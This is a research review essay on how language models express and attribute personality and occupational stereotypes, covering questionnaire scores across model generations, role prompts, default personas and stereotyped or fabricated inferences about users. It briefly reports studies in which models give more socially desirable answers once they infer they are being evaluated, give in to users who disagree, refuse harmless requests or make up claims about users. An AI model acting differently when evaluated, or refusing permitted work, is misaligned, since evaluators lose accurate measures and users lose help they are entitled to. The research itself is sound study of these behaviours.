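Researchers have measured personality across model generations, but usually only that of the model's default persona. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) gave three OpenAI models a 44-item Big Five questionnaire twenty times each. The table shows the average scores on a scale from 1 to 5, with standard deviations in brackets. The standard deviations describe variation between runs for the models and between people for the humans.

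| Respondent | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 4.58 (0.12) | 4.06 (0.12) | 3.78 (0.11) | 4.24 (0.13) | 1.96 (0.20) |
| GPT-4o | 4.68 (0.25) | 4.12 (0.32) | 3.15 (0.28) | 4.27 (0.32) | 1.98 (0.39) |
| GPT-5 | 4.69 (0.17) | 4.69 (0.16) | 3.10 (0.37) | 4.27 (0.18) | 2.11 (0.21) |
| Humans | 3.98 (0.66) | 3.55 (0.73) | 3.18 (0.90) | 3.66 (0.72) | 3.04 (0.88) |

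Only two changes between successive models clearly exceed the noise. Extraversion fell by 0.63 between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, and conscientiousness rose by 0.57 between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Both changes are at least seven times their standard errors, while every other change is less than twice its standard error. Both are also large compared with differences between people, at 0.7 to 0.8 of the human standard deviation.

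Sakai and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may score higher on conscientiousness because it makes fewer things up and reasons more consistently, but they did not test this. GPT-5 might equally have learned to choose the more respectable answer on a questionnaire.

In *The Narcissus Hypothesis*, Cadei and Internò (2025) propose something close to that second explanation. They argue that models are drifting towards socially desirable answers as developers train them on human approval and on text from earlier models. They gathered published Big Five scores for 31 models released between 2020 and 2025. On a scale from 0 to 1, conscientiousness rose by an average of 0.077 a year and agreeableness by 0.058, while neuroticism fell by 0.055. Extraversion showed no clear trend.

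The trend is plausible, but its cause is less certain. The scores come from several research groups using different questionnaires, so a change in testers or methods could look like a change in the models. Sakai and colleagues tested three models under nearly the same conditions. Across those models, conscientiousness followed the trend, but agreeableness and neuroticism barely changed.

*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, including several later versions, using eleven questionnaires in Russian. On a questionnaire with sixteen personality scales, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had nearly identical profiles, much as ChatGPT and GPT-4 did for occupations. A later OpenAI model, GPT-6-Luna, stood out for its emotional stability, scoring 91 out of 100.

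However, Fedorinina and colleagues also found high neuroticism in almost all the models, whereas Sakai and colleagues found it well below the human average. The two studies used different questionnaires and languages. Fedorinina and colleagues also told each model that it was a human taking a test, so they did not strictly measure a default persona. Differences between the two studies' scores are therefore not reliable evidence of progress.

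A model's answers about itself are also only indirect evidence of how it would describe barbers. If GPT-5 tends to agree with any statement about being organised, it might rate every occupation as more organised than GPT-4o would, and the differences between occupations could stay the same. This would be easy to test, but nobody seems to have done so.

### What a fair comparison needs

Rao and colleagues printed all sixty statements and released their code, so other researchers could put the same questions to current models. They would have to keep the wording the same, because *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that score patterns on reworded questionnaires only partly resembled those on the originals, though the match was closer in the larger models.

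According to the published robustness scores, putting the seven answer options in a fixed order instead of shuffling them moved ChatGPT's profile of barbers by 7.9 points, more than twice the distance between ChatGPT and GPT-4. Researchers who dropped the shuffling in a new study could easily mistake this effect for a difference between model generations.

The researchers would also need to record which version of each model they used. The 2023 study lists two of its models as "gpt-3.5-turbo" and "gpt-4", undated names that can refer to different versions over time. Newer names have the same problem. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that GPT-5-Chat was more polite and more verbose than GPT-4o, while GPT-5.1-Chat was less polite and much less verbose, so a result for "GPT-5" could depend on which version was tested. Fedorinina and colleagues list the dates on which they accessed each model,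 but they also call what appears to be the same model both GPT-6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Luna.

Settings are harder to keep equal. *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) found that temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, affected scores for neuroticism and extraversion. Sakai and colleagues found that it changed the spread of the scores but hardly changed the averages. GPT-5 has no meaningful temperature setting, so they varied the amount of reasoning instead, again with little effect on the averages. When settings can't be matched, checking several of them is probably the best available substitute.

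The number of runs should depend on the size of the change researchers want to detect. Fifteen were enough to tell InstructGPT from ChatGPT. For barbers, chance alone would produce a typical gap of 3.4 points between ChatGPT and GPT-4, and reducing that to 1 point would take about 170 runs of each model. The results should include the scores and their spread, not just the nicknames. They should also include "people" as a reference group, to show whether a model describes barbers differently or just answers the whole questionnaire differently.

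Such a study could show that two models differ but not why, because a new release usually changes the training data, model size and tuning all at once. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) points out that research on occupational bias in modern language models mostly tests only the finished model, which reveals little about how the bias develops during training. Giving the questionnaire to saved copies of one model from successive stages of training would show when its profiles of barbers and mathematicians begin to diverge, and whether the final tuning narrows or widens the gap.

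## Giving the model a job: role-assignment experiments

Telling a model that it is an economist or a nurse can show whether its associations with the job affect what it writes. Those associations are easier to miss in its writing than in its answers to a questionnaire about people in that job. Someone who asks a chatbot to be "an experienced nurse" probably wants it to use medical knowledge without changing its temperament.

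Developers often assign models a role, usually in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user writes anything. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,309 system prompts, over 90% of which gave the model a role or an identity.

### One occupation for each kind of interest

Reusens and colleagues picked one occupation for each of Holland's six kinds of interest: a pilot (realistic), an economist (investigative), an actor (artistic), a nurse (social), a CEO (enterprising) and a sales assistant (conventional). They kept the instruction minimal, something like "You are a character who is a nurse". In separate runs they assigned moods, personalities and political views instead, to compare occupations with other kinds of persona.

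They tested five open models, Qwen-2.5 32B, Ministral-8B and three Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and ran everything five times. Each model had five kinds of task:

- answering surveys, including a Big Five questionnaire, one item per conversation
- writing essays
- writing social media posts
- answering single open-ended questions, such as one about its taste in music
- continuing the conversation after a small Llama model had replied to its answer

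The surveys have their own scoring keys, but Reusens and colleagues split each Big Five score at the midpoint, which discards information as a type test does. For the other tasks, GPT-4o judged each text, choosing between "extrovert" and "introvert" (and likewise for the other traits) and rating its confidence from 1 to 4. Ratings of 1 or 2 counted as neutral.

To check GPT-4o's judgements, the researchers labelled 100 examples by hand and got a Cohen's kappa of 0.68. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. With two equally common labels, 0.68 would mean agreeing on 84% of cases. That is decent, but the check pooled all the categories, so it doesn't show how well GPT-4o recognises extraversion in particular.

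Their main measure is entropy, which is low when a model keeps getting the same label and high when the labels are scattered:

H = −Σ p log p / log n

In this formula, p is the share of responses with a given label, the sum is over all labels, and n is the number of possible labels. Suppose a model playing a nurse writes ten posts. If all ten count as extraverted, the entropy H is 0. If nine are extraverted and one is introverted, H is 0.47, and an even split gives the maximum of 1. A neutral post is randomly assigned one of the two labels, so six extraverted posts and four neutral ones would typically count as eight extraverted and two introverted, giving an H of 0.72.

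Ten introverted posts would also have an entropy of 0, so entropy can't show which trait the model expressed. Reusens and colleagues also report an average for each trait, from 0 (e.g. introverted) to 1 (e.g. extraverted). A score near 0.5 means the model was inconsistent or didn't express the trait at all.

With Qwen, every occupation came out extraverted except the economist, who was more introverted. Reusens and colleagues present Qwen as representative because its scores correlated at 0.70, on average, with those of the other models, but that still allows for real differences between models. The economist was the only investigative occupation, so we can't tell whether Qwen associates introversion with economists or with research work in general.

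A follow-up with longer descriptions complicates the picture. Reusens and colleagues gave Qwen five personas from a public collection:

- a data scientist who builds search engines
- a human resources manager who helps foreign employees with immigration paperwork
- a policy advisor on endangered plants
- a fan of Bristol's underground music scene
- a middle-aged woman who can't understand the appeal of tattoos

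Only the music fan came out extraverted. The human resources manager did not, which suggests that Qwen didn't simply make most working people outgoing. The mentions of paperwork and plants may have affected the results as much as the jobs did.

Assigning Qwen a mood also affected which occupation its answers suggested. When the instruction assigned only a sad mood, Qwen's answers became more introverted and less conscientious, and most often suggested an artistic occupation. With a happy mood, they sounded more like those of someone in a social occupation.

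### Weaker effects in conversation

In surveys, essays and posts, the models were more consistent on the characteristics that the persona specified than on those it left open. In single answers and short conversations, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10 and 0.09). These tests pool occupations with moods, personalities and political views, and a p-value of 0.09 does not rule out an effect. Still, Reusens and colleagues sensibly explain that a question about music gives a model playing a nurse few chances to sound like one.

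Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found the same thing with a more direct test. They gave two small open models six occupational roles, including a corporate lawyer, a law professor and a cashier. The models answered the same 90 questions in each role, 15 from that role's field and 75 from the other roles' fields. A judge model then tried to identify which of the six roles each answer came from.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the judge identified the role from 94% of the answers within the role's field but only 26% of those outside it, where guessing would get 17%. The prompts also described the habits and style of reasoning that should appear in both kinds of answer, so the role might be even harder to identify if the prompt gave only a job title.

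The models also became slightly worse at staying in role over conversations of 30 turns. On a scale from 0 to 3, Qwen's average score for staying in role fell from 2.37 in the first five turns to 2.19 in the last five, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 2.44 to 2.11. Users who assign a role at the start of a long conversation can therefore expect the model to follow it a little less closely by the end.

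### The occupation or the situation

A job usually comes with a situation. A salesperson talks to customers about products, and anyone in that conversation might sound purposeful. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that helps separate the effect of the job from the effect of the situation, although it includes only one real occupation.

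They used GPT-5.2, a much newer model than the ones above, and varied three parts of its instructions:

- **Trait:** none, or a high level of one of the Big Five
- **Role:** a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop, or a customer in the shop
- **Style:** none, emotional or rational

Each of the 54 combinations had 20 dialogues in English and 20 in Japanese, for a total of 1,080 in each language. Each dialogue had ten turns, and a second copy of the model played the other party. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the first speaker on each Big Five trait from 1 to 5.

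Even with no trait or style in the prompt, both the salesperson and the customer came across as more conscientious and less open than the chat partner. Being a customer is not an occupation, so these shifts probably come from the task of buying and selling a television rather than from an idea of what salespeople are like. Comparing only the salesperson with the chat partner could easily have made the shifts look like an occupational stereotype.

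The researchers then compared how much the role and the trait instruction mattered. The table gives omega squared, an estimate of the share of variation between dialogues that a factor explains. Each row covers 120 English dialogues with no style instruction, half with the trait in the prompt and half without. The last column gives the share explained by the trait instruction having different effects in different roles.

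| Expressed trait | Trait instruction | Role | Combination of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.254 | 0.424 | 0.122 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.134 | 0.171 | 0.200 |
| Extraversion | 0.291 | 0.245 | 0.000 |
| Agreeableness | 0.053 | 0.077 | 0.019 |
| Neuroticism | 0.926 | 0.031 | 0.009 |

For openness, the role mattered more than an explicit instruction to be open. The instruction mattered more for neuroticism, since GPT-5.2 produced an anxious speaker in any role when the prompt asked for one. In the salesperson role, instructions to be extraverted, agreeable, conscientious or open all produced similar overall profiles, and only the instruction to be neurotic produced a clearly different one.

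These shares depend on which conditions the researchers included. When Nagao and colleagues added the emotional and rational dialogues, the trait instruction's share for openness (0.305) rose above the role's (0.247). Comparing only the salesperson and the customer would probably have shrunk the role's share much further, because the chat partner was the role that stood out on openness. The 0.42 figure is therefore not a general measure of how strongly jobs affect a model's openness.

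Style had the largest influence on conscientiousness and agreeableness, at about 0.40 for each. Speakers seemed more conscientious when their style was rational and more agreeable when it was emotional. This suggests that an assigned occupation could change a model's apparent personality by changing its style, without any belief about the people who do that job. For example, if a model writes in a drier tone as an accountant, readers may find it dutiful.

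The English and Japanese results were broadly similar, typically differing by 0.3 to 0.5 points on the five-point scale. One of the largest gaps was for the salesperson, who stayed calmer in Japanese than in English when instructed to be neurotic but rational.

### Occupations on a map of values

Studies of one or six occupations are too small to show how a model characterises occupations in general. *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Eren, Brennen and colleagues, 2026) covers 234 occupations with five open-weight models (Llama 3.3, Llama 4, Gemma 3 and two sizes of GPT-OSS). It measures values instead of personality, using ten questions from large international surveys on topics including happiness, trust, authority, signing petitions, religion, national pride and what children should learn.

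A typical prompt began "You are an average human being working as an accountant" and continued with a survey question and an instruction to answer only with a number. Eren and colleagues then placed each occupation on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which political scientists use to compare countries. One axis runs from "survival" values, such as economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance and participation. The other runs from traditional to secular values.

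The calculation has four steps:

1. Convert the ten answers to numbers. For each one, subtract the average human answer and divide by the standard deviation among humans.
2. Multiply the ten results by ten weights and add them up. One set of weights gives a score for the first axis and another set gives a score for the second. Both sets come from an analysis of how human respondents' answers vary together.
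3. Rescale the scores to match the published map. The first coordinate is 1.81 times its score plus 0.38, and the second is 1.61 times its score minus 0.01.
4. Average the coordinates over several wordings of the prompt, such as "typical human being" instead of "average human being".

A model that gave the average human answer to every question would therefore be at (0.38, −0.01). In an invented example, if its answer to one question were instead one standard deviation above average, and that question had a weight of 0.3 on the first axis, the model's point would move 0.54 units along that axis.

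The occupations stayed in a fairly small part of the map, mostly on the self-expression side and near the Protestant European countries. Within that region they differed by field:

- Design, counselling, social services and computer science research were furthest towards self-expression.
- Accounting, insurance, cybersecurity and intelligence analysis were more secular and closer to the "Confucian" group of countries.
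- Construction, repair and law enforcement were nearer the centre.
- Religion and theology were more traditional.

Some of these shifts can be explained without stereotypes. A model playing a pastor will presumably say that religion matters, and that answer alone moves the pastor towards the traditional side. The position of accountants is more interesting because none of the ten questions is obviously related to accounting.

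Eren and colleagues assigned each occupation to the nearest group of countries, even if that group was far away, so the group labels are easy to misread. For example, police officers, judges and military officers were often the occupations closest to the African-Islamic group, but they were still far from it. The models also disagreed on details such as which occupations were nearest to Orthodox Europe. These were mostly in policing, prisons, law and insurance for Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS, but included pipefitters and building contractors for Llama 3.3.

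Another weakness is that Eren and colleagues used ChatGPT to draft the list of occupations and sort them into fields. They acknowledge that the list may reflect a model's biases. This matters most for the averages by field, which depend on ChatGPT's grouping of jobs as well as on the other models' answers in those roles. The results for individual occupations are less affected, although ChatGPT still influenced which ones the study included.

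### Default personas and missing baselines

If a model playing a nurse sounds kind and organised, the role may not be the cause, because most chatbots sound that way without one.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this default persona inside three open models. They had each model play 275 characters, recorded its internal activations (the numbers it computes while writing), and compared them with its activations when it answered as itself. The characters differed most in how much they resembled the default assistant. Reviewers, consultants and analysts were among the closest to it, and ghosts, bards and tricksters were among the furthest. The traits closest to the default included "calm", "methodical" and "conscientious" in Gemma 2, and "patient", "diplomatic" and "supportive" in Llama 3.3.

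Many professional roles are close to what the model already does. Lu and colleagues observed that models told to act as a lawyer or a researcher often kept describing themselves as an AI that could offer legal advice or do research. Other occupations may take a model further from its default. One of the main dimensions of variation in Llama 3.3 seemed to run from passionate to robotic, and the mathematician and robot roles were both near the robotic end.

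The default persona is also flattering. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave a 100-item Big Five questionnaire to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models shifted their answers towards the socially desirable end of each trait once they could infer they were being evaluated. Part of this comes from tuning. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared six models before and after tuning and found that the tuned versions described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic.

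A model can appear to play a role successfully when it is only giving its default answers. In an early study, *Open Models, Closed Minds?*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2024) gave the 16personalities.com statements to twelve open models. Without a persona, most came out as ENFJ, the "Protagonist". La Cava and Tagarelli then told the models to have each of the sixteen types, and later added a matching profession chosen by psychologists. Adding the profession helped in only four models. Nine of the twelve played an ENFJ teacher almost perfectly, but most of those nine were giving their usual answers. The study never assigned a profession on its own, so its results can't show the effect of a job without an assigned personality.

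The remedy is to give the same model the same tasks without an occupation, then subtract this no-role baseline from its score in each role. As an invented example, suppose Qwen scores 0.80 for extraversion as a nurse and 0.40 as an economist. Subtracting its no-role score from each would show how much each occupation raised or lowered its extraversion score.

- If it scores 0.75 with no role, the nurse role adds almost nothing and the economist role makes the model much more introverted.
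- If it scores 0.45 with no role, the economist is close to normal and the nurse role makes the model much more outgoing.

Reusens and colleagues report no run without a persona, so their finding fits both readings. They describe the default as happy, conscientious, agreeable, open and emotionally stable, but do not call it extraverted, and four of the five longer personas weren't extraverted either. The economist differed from the nurse on either reading, but it may well have been the other five jobs that made Qwen outgoing, while the economist persona did not change it.

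If a model's baseline score for conscientiousness is already the highest possible, subtracting it can't show an increase, even for a job that should raise the score. The choice of baseline also matters, because telling a model to play any person at all may change how it writes. When Sampedro Mazon and colleagues subtracted each model's default activations from its activations in a role, between 36% and 84% of the difference (measured by squared length) was common to all six roles. They couldn't say what the common part represents. For Qwen, it may come partly from the role prompt replacing the line that normally tells the model what it is.

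A good study would therefore have two baselines, one with no role and one with a generic role such as "You are a person with a job". Comparison with the first would measure the total effect of the prompt, and comparison with the second would measure how much of that effect depends on the occupation. Nagao and colleagues come closest with their chat partner role, but it changes the situation as well as the job. Eren and colleagues already use "average human being" in their prompts, so deleting "working as an accountant" would give them a generic baseline.

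### Whether questionnaire answers predict behaviour

A more basic objection is that a model's answers about itself may have little connection to its behaviour. A model given the role of an economist could tick "I am reserved" and then behave exactly as it does in the role of a nurse.

Han and colleagues compared twelve tuned models' questionnaire scores with their behaviour on tasks adapted from psychology. One task was a card game that measures risk-taking, and another checked whether a model would abandon its answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagreed. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that research on humans would predict, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

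Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their agreeableness scores but had little or no consistent effect on how often they gave in to the user. This is worrying for role-assignment studies, which use nearly the same method of changing the persona and then giving a questionnaire.

Part of the problem is that the Big Five traits are broad. Even in humans, correlations between such traits and a specific behaviour rarely exceed about 0.20, as Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They instead asked eleven models about the exact behaviour being tested, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in the card game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation across three tasks was 0.40, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 for the best Big Five traits.

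That is an improvement, but a model that can see its earlier answers may just be staying consistent with them. In separate conversations, the link disappeared for giving in to the user and remained only for some other behaviours. Personas made the models' self-descriptions more stable between conversations but did not make their behaviour match those descriptions.

Questions written specially for language models don't solve the problem either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) asked models about habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding unnecessary disclaimers, and had human raters assess samples of the models' writing. The average correlation between the models' answers and the human ratings was 0.09. The highest was 0.40, for verbosity, but with only 25 models even that could be chance. *Evaluating Alignment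 of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements into scenarios and also found that 25 models' self-descriptions poorly predicted their choices.

None of these studies assigned occupations, and most compared one model with another. Changing the same model's assigned role from nurse to economist may alter its behaviour more than its questionnaire scores would suggest. Some evidence suggests that occupational personas affect more than tone. *Exploring the Impact of Occupational Personas on Domain-Specific QA* found that models given personas based on Holland's types answered specialist questions less accurately than they did with no persona. Even the investigative persona reduced accuracy, although Holland's theory would predict an advantage.

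The objection is most serious for the cultural map, because Eren and colleagues have only one-number answers to survey questions. Their results therefore describe a model's stated values when it plays an accountant or a pastor. They leave to future work the question of whether a model playing an auditor would make different recommendations from one playing a counsellor. La Cava and Tagarelli's results have the same limitation.

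Nagao and colleagues' results are stronger evidence because they never asked GPT-5.2 to describe itself. Their dialogues directly show the relevant behaviour, at least for the question of how a salesperson chatbot comes across to a customer. The essays and posts that Reusens and colleagues collected are also direct evidence about writing, but their published averages for the economist appear to combine these with the questionnaire results, so we can't tell how introverted the economist was in writing alone.

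Both studies still depend on model judges, which may have the same associations as the models they assess. On one broad measure of helpfulness, Contreras found that the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only at 0.18 with human ratings of the same kind of behaviour. Nagao and colleagues checked their ratings with a second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, and got correlations from 0.50 for agreeableness to 0.90 for neuroticism, but had no human ratings.

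Occupations add another problem, because the text can reveal the assigned job. In the experiments by Sampedro Mazon and colleagues, Llama named its own role in about a quarter of its answers. A judge that reads "as an economist, I..." might call the writer introverted because of the word "economist". Removing such phrases before judging would be a simple way to find out how much of the economist's introversion comes from the writing and how much from the judge's assumptions about economists.

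## What models assume about a person from their occupation

A judge model that calls a writer introverted because of the word "economist" is assuming something about a person from their job, although nobody asked it what economists are like. The same can happen when a model writes a story about a surgeon, invents a customer for a market researcher or recommends a present for a teacher, because it has to fill in details the user left out. These assumptions end up in text that people use, so they probably matter more than questionnaire answers. They are also harder to measure, and most researchers have counted something simpler than personality, such as pronouns.

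### Stories about doctors, surgeons and nurses

*Gender Representation of Health Care Professionals in Large Language Model–Generated Stories* (Menz, Kuderer and colleagues, 2024) uses the main characters' pronouns to find out which gender four models gave to health workers. The models are long out of date, so the paper's percentages are mainly of historical interest.

The researchers combined ten openings, such as "Write a 100-word story about a nurse", with ten endings to make 100 prompts. They ran each prompt five times for each profession and model, which gave 6,000 stories. The table shows how often the character was a woman, with US census figures for comparison.

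| Source | Doctors | Surgeons | Nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 36% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 84% | 80% | 98% |
| Gemini Pro | 68% | 64% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 79% | 59% | 100% |
| US workforce | 39% | 18% | 88% |

All four models over-represented women among nurses, doctors and surgeons. They exaggerated the real female majority among nurses, and three of them portrayed most doctors and surgeons as women, although most are men.

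In the second phase, Menz and colleagues put a descriptive word before the profession, as in "a humble nurse". They used six words for each Big Five trait, three for high levels and three for low, and six for seniority, such as "chief" and "trainee". Combining these 36 words with 100 prompts, three professions and four models produced another 43,200 prompts.

For doctors and surgeons, the added word often determined the character's gender. "Arrogant", "impolite" and "unempathetic" each cut the share of women below 12% in every model, including GPT-4, whose doctors were otherwise women 84% of the time. "Unimaginative" and "uninquisitive" had almost the same effect. So did "incompetent" and "procrastinative", except that 31% of such doctors in GPT-4 were still women. "Angry" had a weaker effect, with women still making up 43% of doctors in GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. Words for seniority also lowered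 the share of women in some cases, such as GPT-3.5-turbo's doctors and surgeons.

Neither the trait nor the level of seniority made a significant difference for nurses, and at least 92% were women in every case. Arrogant surgeons, by contrast, were nearly always men.

One explanation is that the models associated arrogance with men. Another is that most of the words that led the models to write about men are insults, and developers may have tuned the models in a way that made them less likely to cast a woman as the incompetent surgeon. Extraversion fits this second explanation, because its words ("quiet", "loud", "assertive") are milder and it is the only trait without a consistent effect across the four models. The results for nurses don't fit it, since the models readily wrote about arrogant female nurses. Both explanations may be partly right.

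The models' stories also differ from research on real doctors. Menz and colleagues cite studies in which female doctors scored higher than male doctors on neuroticism and lower on openness, but in the stories, neurotic doctors were more often men and open-minded doctors were more often women.

The researchers specified the characters' personalities in the prompt and counted their genders, so the results can't show what personality a model gives a surgeon when the prompt doesn't mention one. Finding that out would require scoring the characters in the 6,000 original stories for personality.

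### Invented workers

The audit of 41 occupations by van der Linden and colleagues came closer to letting the models invent the whole person. Each prompt asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 or Mistral Medium for a profile of someone in a given job in the United States, with a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography. The benchmark was the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for 2023, which describe the actual workforce rather than a desirable one.

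On average, the models under-represented white workers by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, and over-represented Hispanic workers by 17 and Asian workers by 12. The gap for Black workers was the smallest, but because they make up a much smaller share of the workforce than white workers, the models left them out of many occupations almost entirely. Some individual results were far more extreme, such as Mistral's over-representation of Asian biologists by 87 points.

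The models tended to give all or nearly all workers in an occupation the same gender. In the median occupation, the share was 100% for DeepSeek and Mistral, 99% for GPT-4 and 89% for Gemini.

However, the models did not always choose the stereotypical gender. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the model's majority gender was the opposite of the real one, and in 20 of those a mostly male job became mostly female. Women make up 23% of American chefs, but all four models made most of their chefs women. Gemini made 85% of its software developers women, compared with 20% in reality. Van der Linden and colleagues suspect that developers tuned Gemini for diversity. If so, the tuning reversed the majority in some jobs but did not produce a realistic mixture.

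The audit did not measure personality, but every profile also includes motivations and a biography, and the researchers have released the data. Anyone could score the biographies on the Big Five personality traits and check whether the accountants, for example, are as similar in personality as they are in gender.

### How gender stereotypes carry personality with them

A model can give people in two occupations different personalities without associating either occupation with any trait. In stories by GPT-3.5-turbo, all the nurses and 36% of the surgeons were women. If the model gave women an average warmth score of 60 and men 50, regardless of job (these scores are invented), its nurses would average 60 and its surgeons 53.6 (0.36 × 60 + 0.64 × 50). The 6.4-point difference would come entirely from gender.

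A model probably also has the direct association. Much of what people write about nurses is about women, and much of it describes nurses as caring, so "nurse", "she" and "caring" tend to occur together in the training text. A model that learns these pairings can use any one of the three words to predict the other two. The experiment with arrogant surgeons shows one such prediction, from a trait to a gender.

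Researchers can separate the two routes by fixing the gender and changing only the job. If a model still describes a female nurse as warmer than a female surgeon, something other than gender must explain the remaining difference. This method resembles callback experiments, in which researchers send employers identical CVs under different names.

Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026) did specify gender in *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, though they were studying the effect of traits. They had six models write 23,400 short texts, such as a teacher's lesson plan, in the role of Indian workers. The 50 occupations included carpenters, nurses and auto-rickshaw drivers. Except for some baselines, each prompt gave the worker a gender and a high or low level of one of nine traits. Six traits came from HEXACO, a personality model similar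 to the Big Five that adds honesty-humility, and the other three were Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy.

Kumar and colleagues used a method similar to the one Fraser and colleagues had used to score ChatGPT's sentences about occupations, but they scored each sentence by whether it was closer to stereotypically male words, such as "decisive", or stereotypically female words, such as "empathetic". They then gave each text the score of its most extreme sentence.

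Machiavellianism and psychopathy made the language more masculine, while openness and emotionality made it more feminine. Several traits had a larger effect than the gender stated in the prompt. This supports the idea that models connect personality with gender, but the direction is inconsistent. Agreeableness and conscientiousness also made the language more masculine, by about as much as psychopathy did, but in the hospital stories agreeable and conscientious doctors were more often women.

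The two studies measured different things, which may explain the conflict. Menz and colleagues counted which gender a model chose, while Kumar and colleagues measured how it wrote once it had a gender. More masculine text is also not necessarily more stereotyped, since a female nurse who writes a decisive report is using language that departs from the stereotype.

Pay is an exception to the general pattern. In the occupations that van der Linden and colleagues could compare, American men earn a median of $7,592 a year more than women in the same job. In the salaries the models gave, the median gap was zero for three of the four models and $750 for Gemini. The models apparently based salary on the job, regardless of the worker's gender. They might assign some personality traits the same way, so a strong gender stereotype about an occupation does not guarantee a matching personality stereotype.

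### Stereotypes in test data

Researchers sometimes ask models for occupational stereotypes. *HEART-Bench* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict what a particular character would do. It uses eleven characters, ten of whom have an extreme level of one Big Five trait. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted these ten, with instructions to give each an occupation "ecologically consistent with the dominant trait". The table shows the results.

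| Trait | Character with a high level | Character with a low level |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Anthropology lecturer | Building-materials retailer |
| Conscientiousness | Project manager | Freelance programmer |
| Extraversion | Sales director | Indie game developer |
| Agreeableness | Non-profit coordinator | Startup co-founder |
| Neuroticism | Freelance content creator | Community GP |

The eleventh character, who is average on everything, is a local journalist.

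Four experts reviewed the eleven character profiles. Under their guidelines, an unusual combination of trait and job was not in itself a reason to reject a profile, but the model had already chosen jobs to fit the traits. The experts revised three profiles without changing any occupations.

This does little to undermine the benchmark, because knowing only a character's occupation barely helped models answer its questions. Each of the 673 questions describes a situation and offers four responses, one written for the character and three for other characters. Given only the character's occupation and an identification number, 16 models chose correctly 24.5% to 29.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With access to the character's memories, the best model reached 64.9%.

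That result is also some of the more direct evidence on personality in open-ended situations. It suggests that job titles are of limited use to a model, since the models could hardly use them to predict behaviour even when the jobs matched the characters' traits. But the test is difficult. In one question, all four characters file the same complaint, and the options differ only in how they do so.

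The bigger risk is that somebody reuses the characters for another purpose. Each has 1,000 invented memories, written to fit both the trait and the job. If a researcher used them to study how personality varies between occupations, the game developer would appear introverted because the prompt required it. A model trained on them would learn the same association.

### Guesses about users

Chatbots with a memory feature can make the same kind of assumption about a real person. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) tested how much models make up about a user when they have little information. They wrote profiles of 150 fictional users, each with 15 attributes such as occupation, hobbies, personality and living situation. They gave the models only three remarks by each user, which typically revealed the occupation and one or two hobbies. One user, for example, mentioned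 working as a software engineer in Seattle, going rock climbing and having a cat that knocked over the coffee.

Twelve models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then did six tasks for each user. They wrote a dating profile and a letter of recommendation, planned a weekend, chose a birthday present, described the user's home and said what stressed the user most. A separate judge model, Claude Opus 4.7, picked out 143,616 claims about the users and sorted them into four categories:

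- grounded, if the claim restated something the user had said
- reasonable, if it followed by one step of common sense
- stereotyped, if it relied on a group the user belonged to, such as the claim that a software engineer's apartment is modern and functional
- fabricated, if nothing supported it

Sun and colleagues count the stereotyped and fabricated claims as "over-inference". The rate averaged 41.6%, ranging from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for the small model Qwen3-8B. A human annotator labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's answers and agreed with the judge on 89.8% of them.

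These rates differ from usual error rates because over-inference includes guesses that happen to be right and claims that the task more or less requires. For example, a letter of recommendation has to praise the person's achievements, but the models were given none, so 40.4% of the claims in the letters were fabricated.

Stereotypes made up only a quarter of the over-inference. On average, 10.5% of a model's claims were stereotyped and 31.1% were random fabrications. The stereotyped share was highest, at 19.8%, when the models described the user's home, where the job was often the only clue.

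Of the 150 users, 50 fit the stereotypes, 50 defy them and 50 have no strong connection to them. One of those who defy them is a male kindergarten teacher who knits and can deadlift 500 pounds. The models over-inferred less about users who defy the stereotypes (37.0%) than about those who fit them (44.8%) or the neutral ones (43.9%). The gap between users who fit the stereotypes and users who defy them appeared in all twelve models, ranging from 4.0 to 10.5 points. Of the overall 7.8-point gap, 5.1 points come from fewer stereotyped claims and 2.7 from fewer fabrications.

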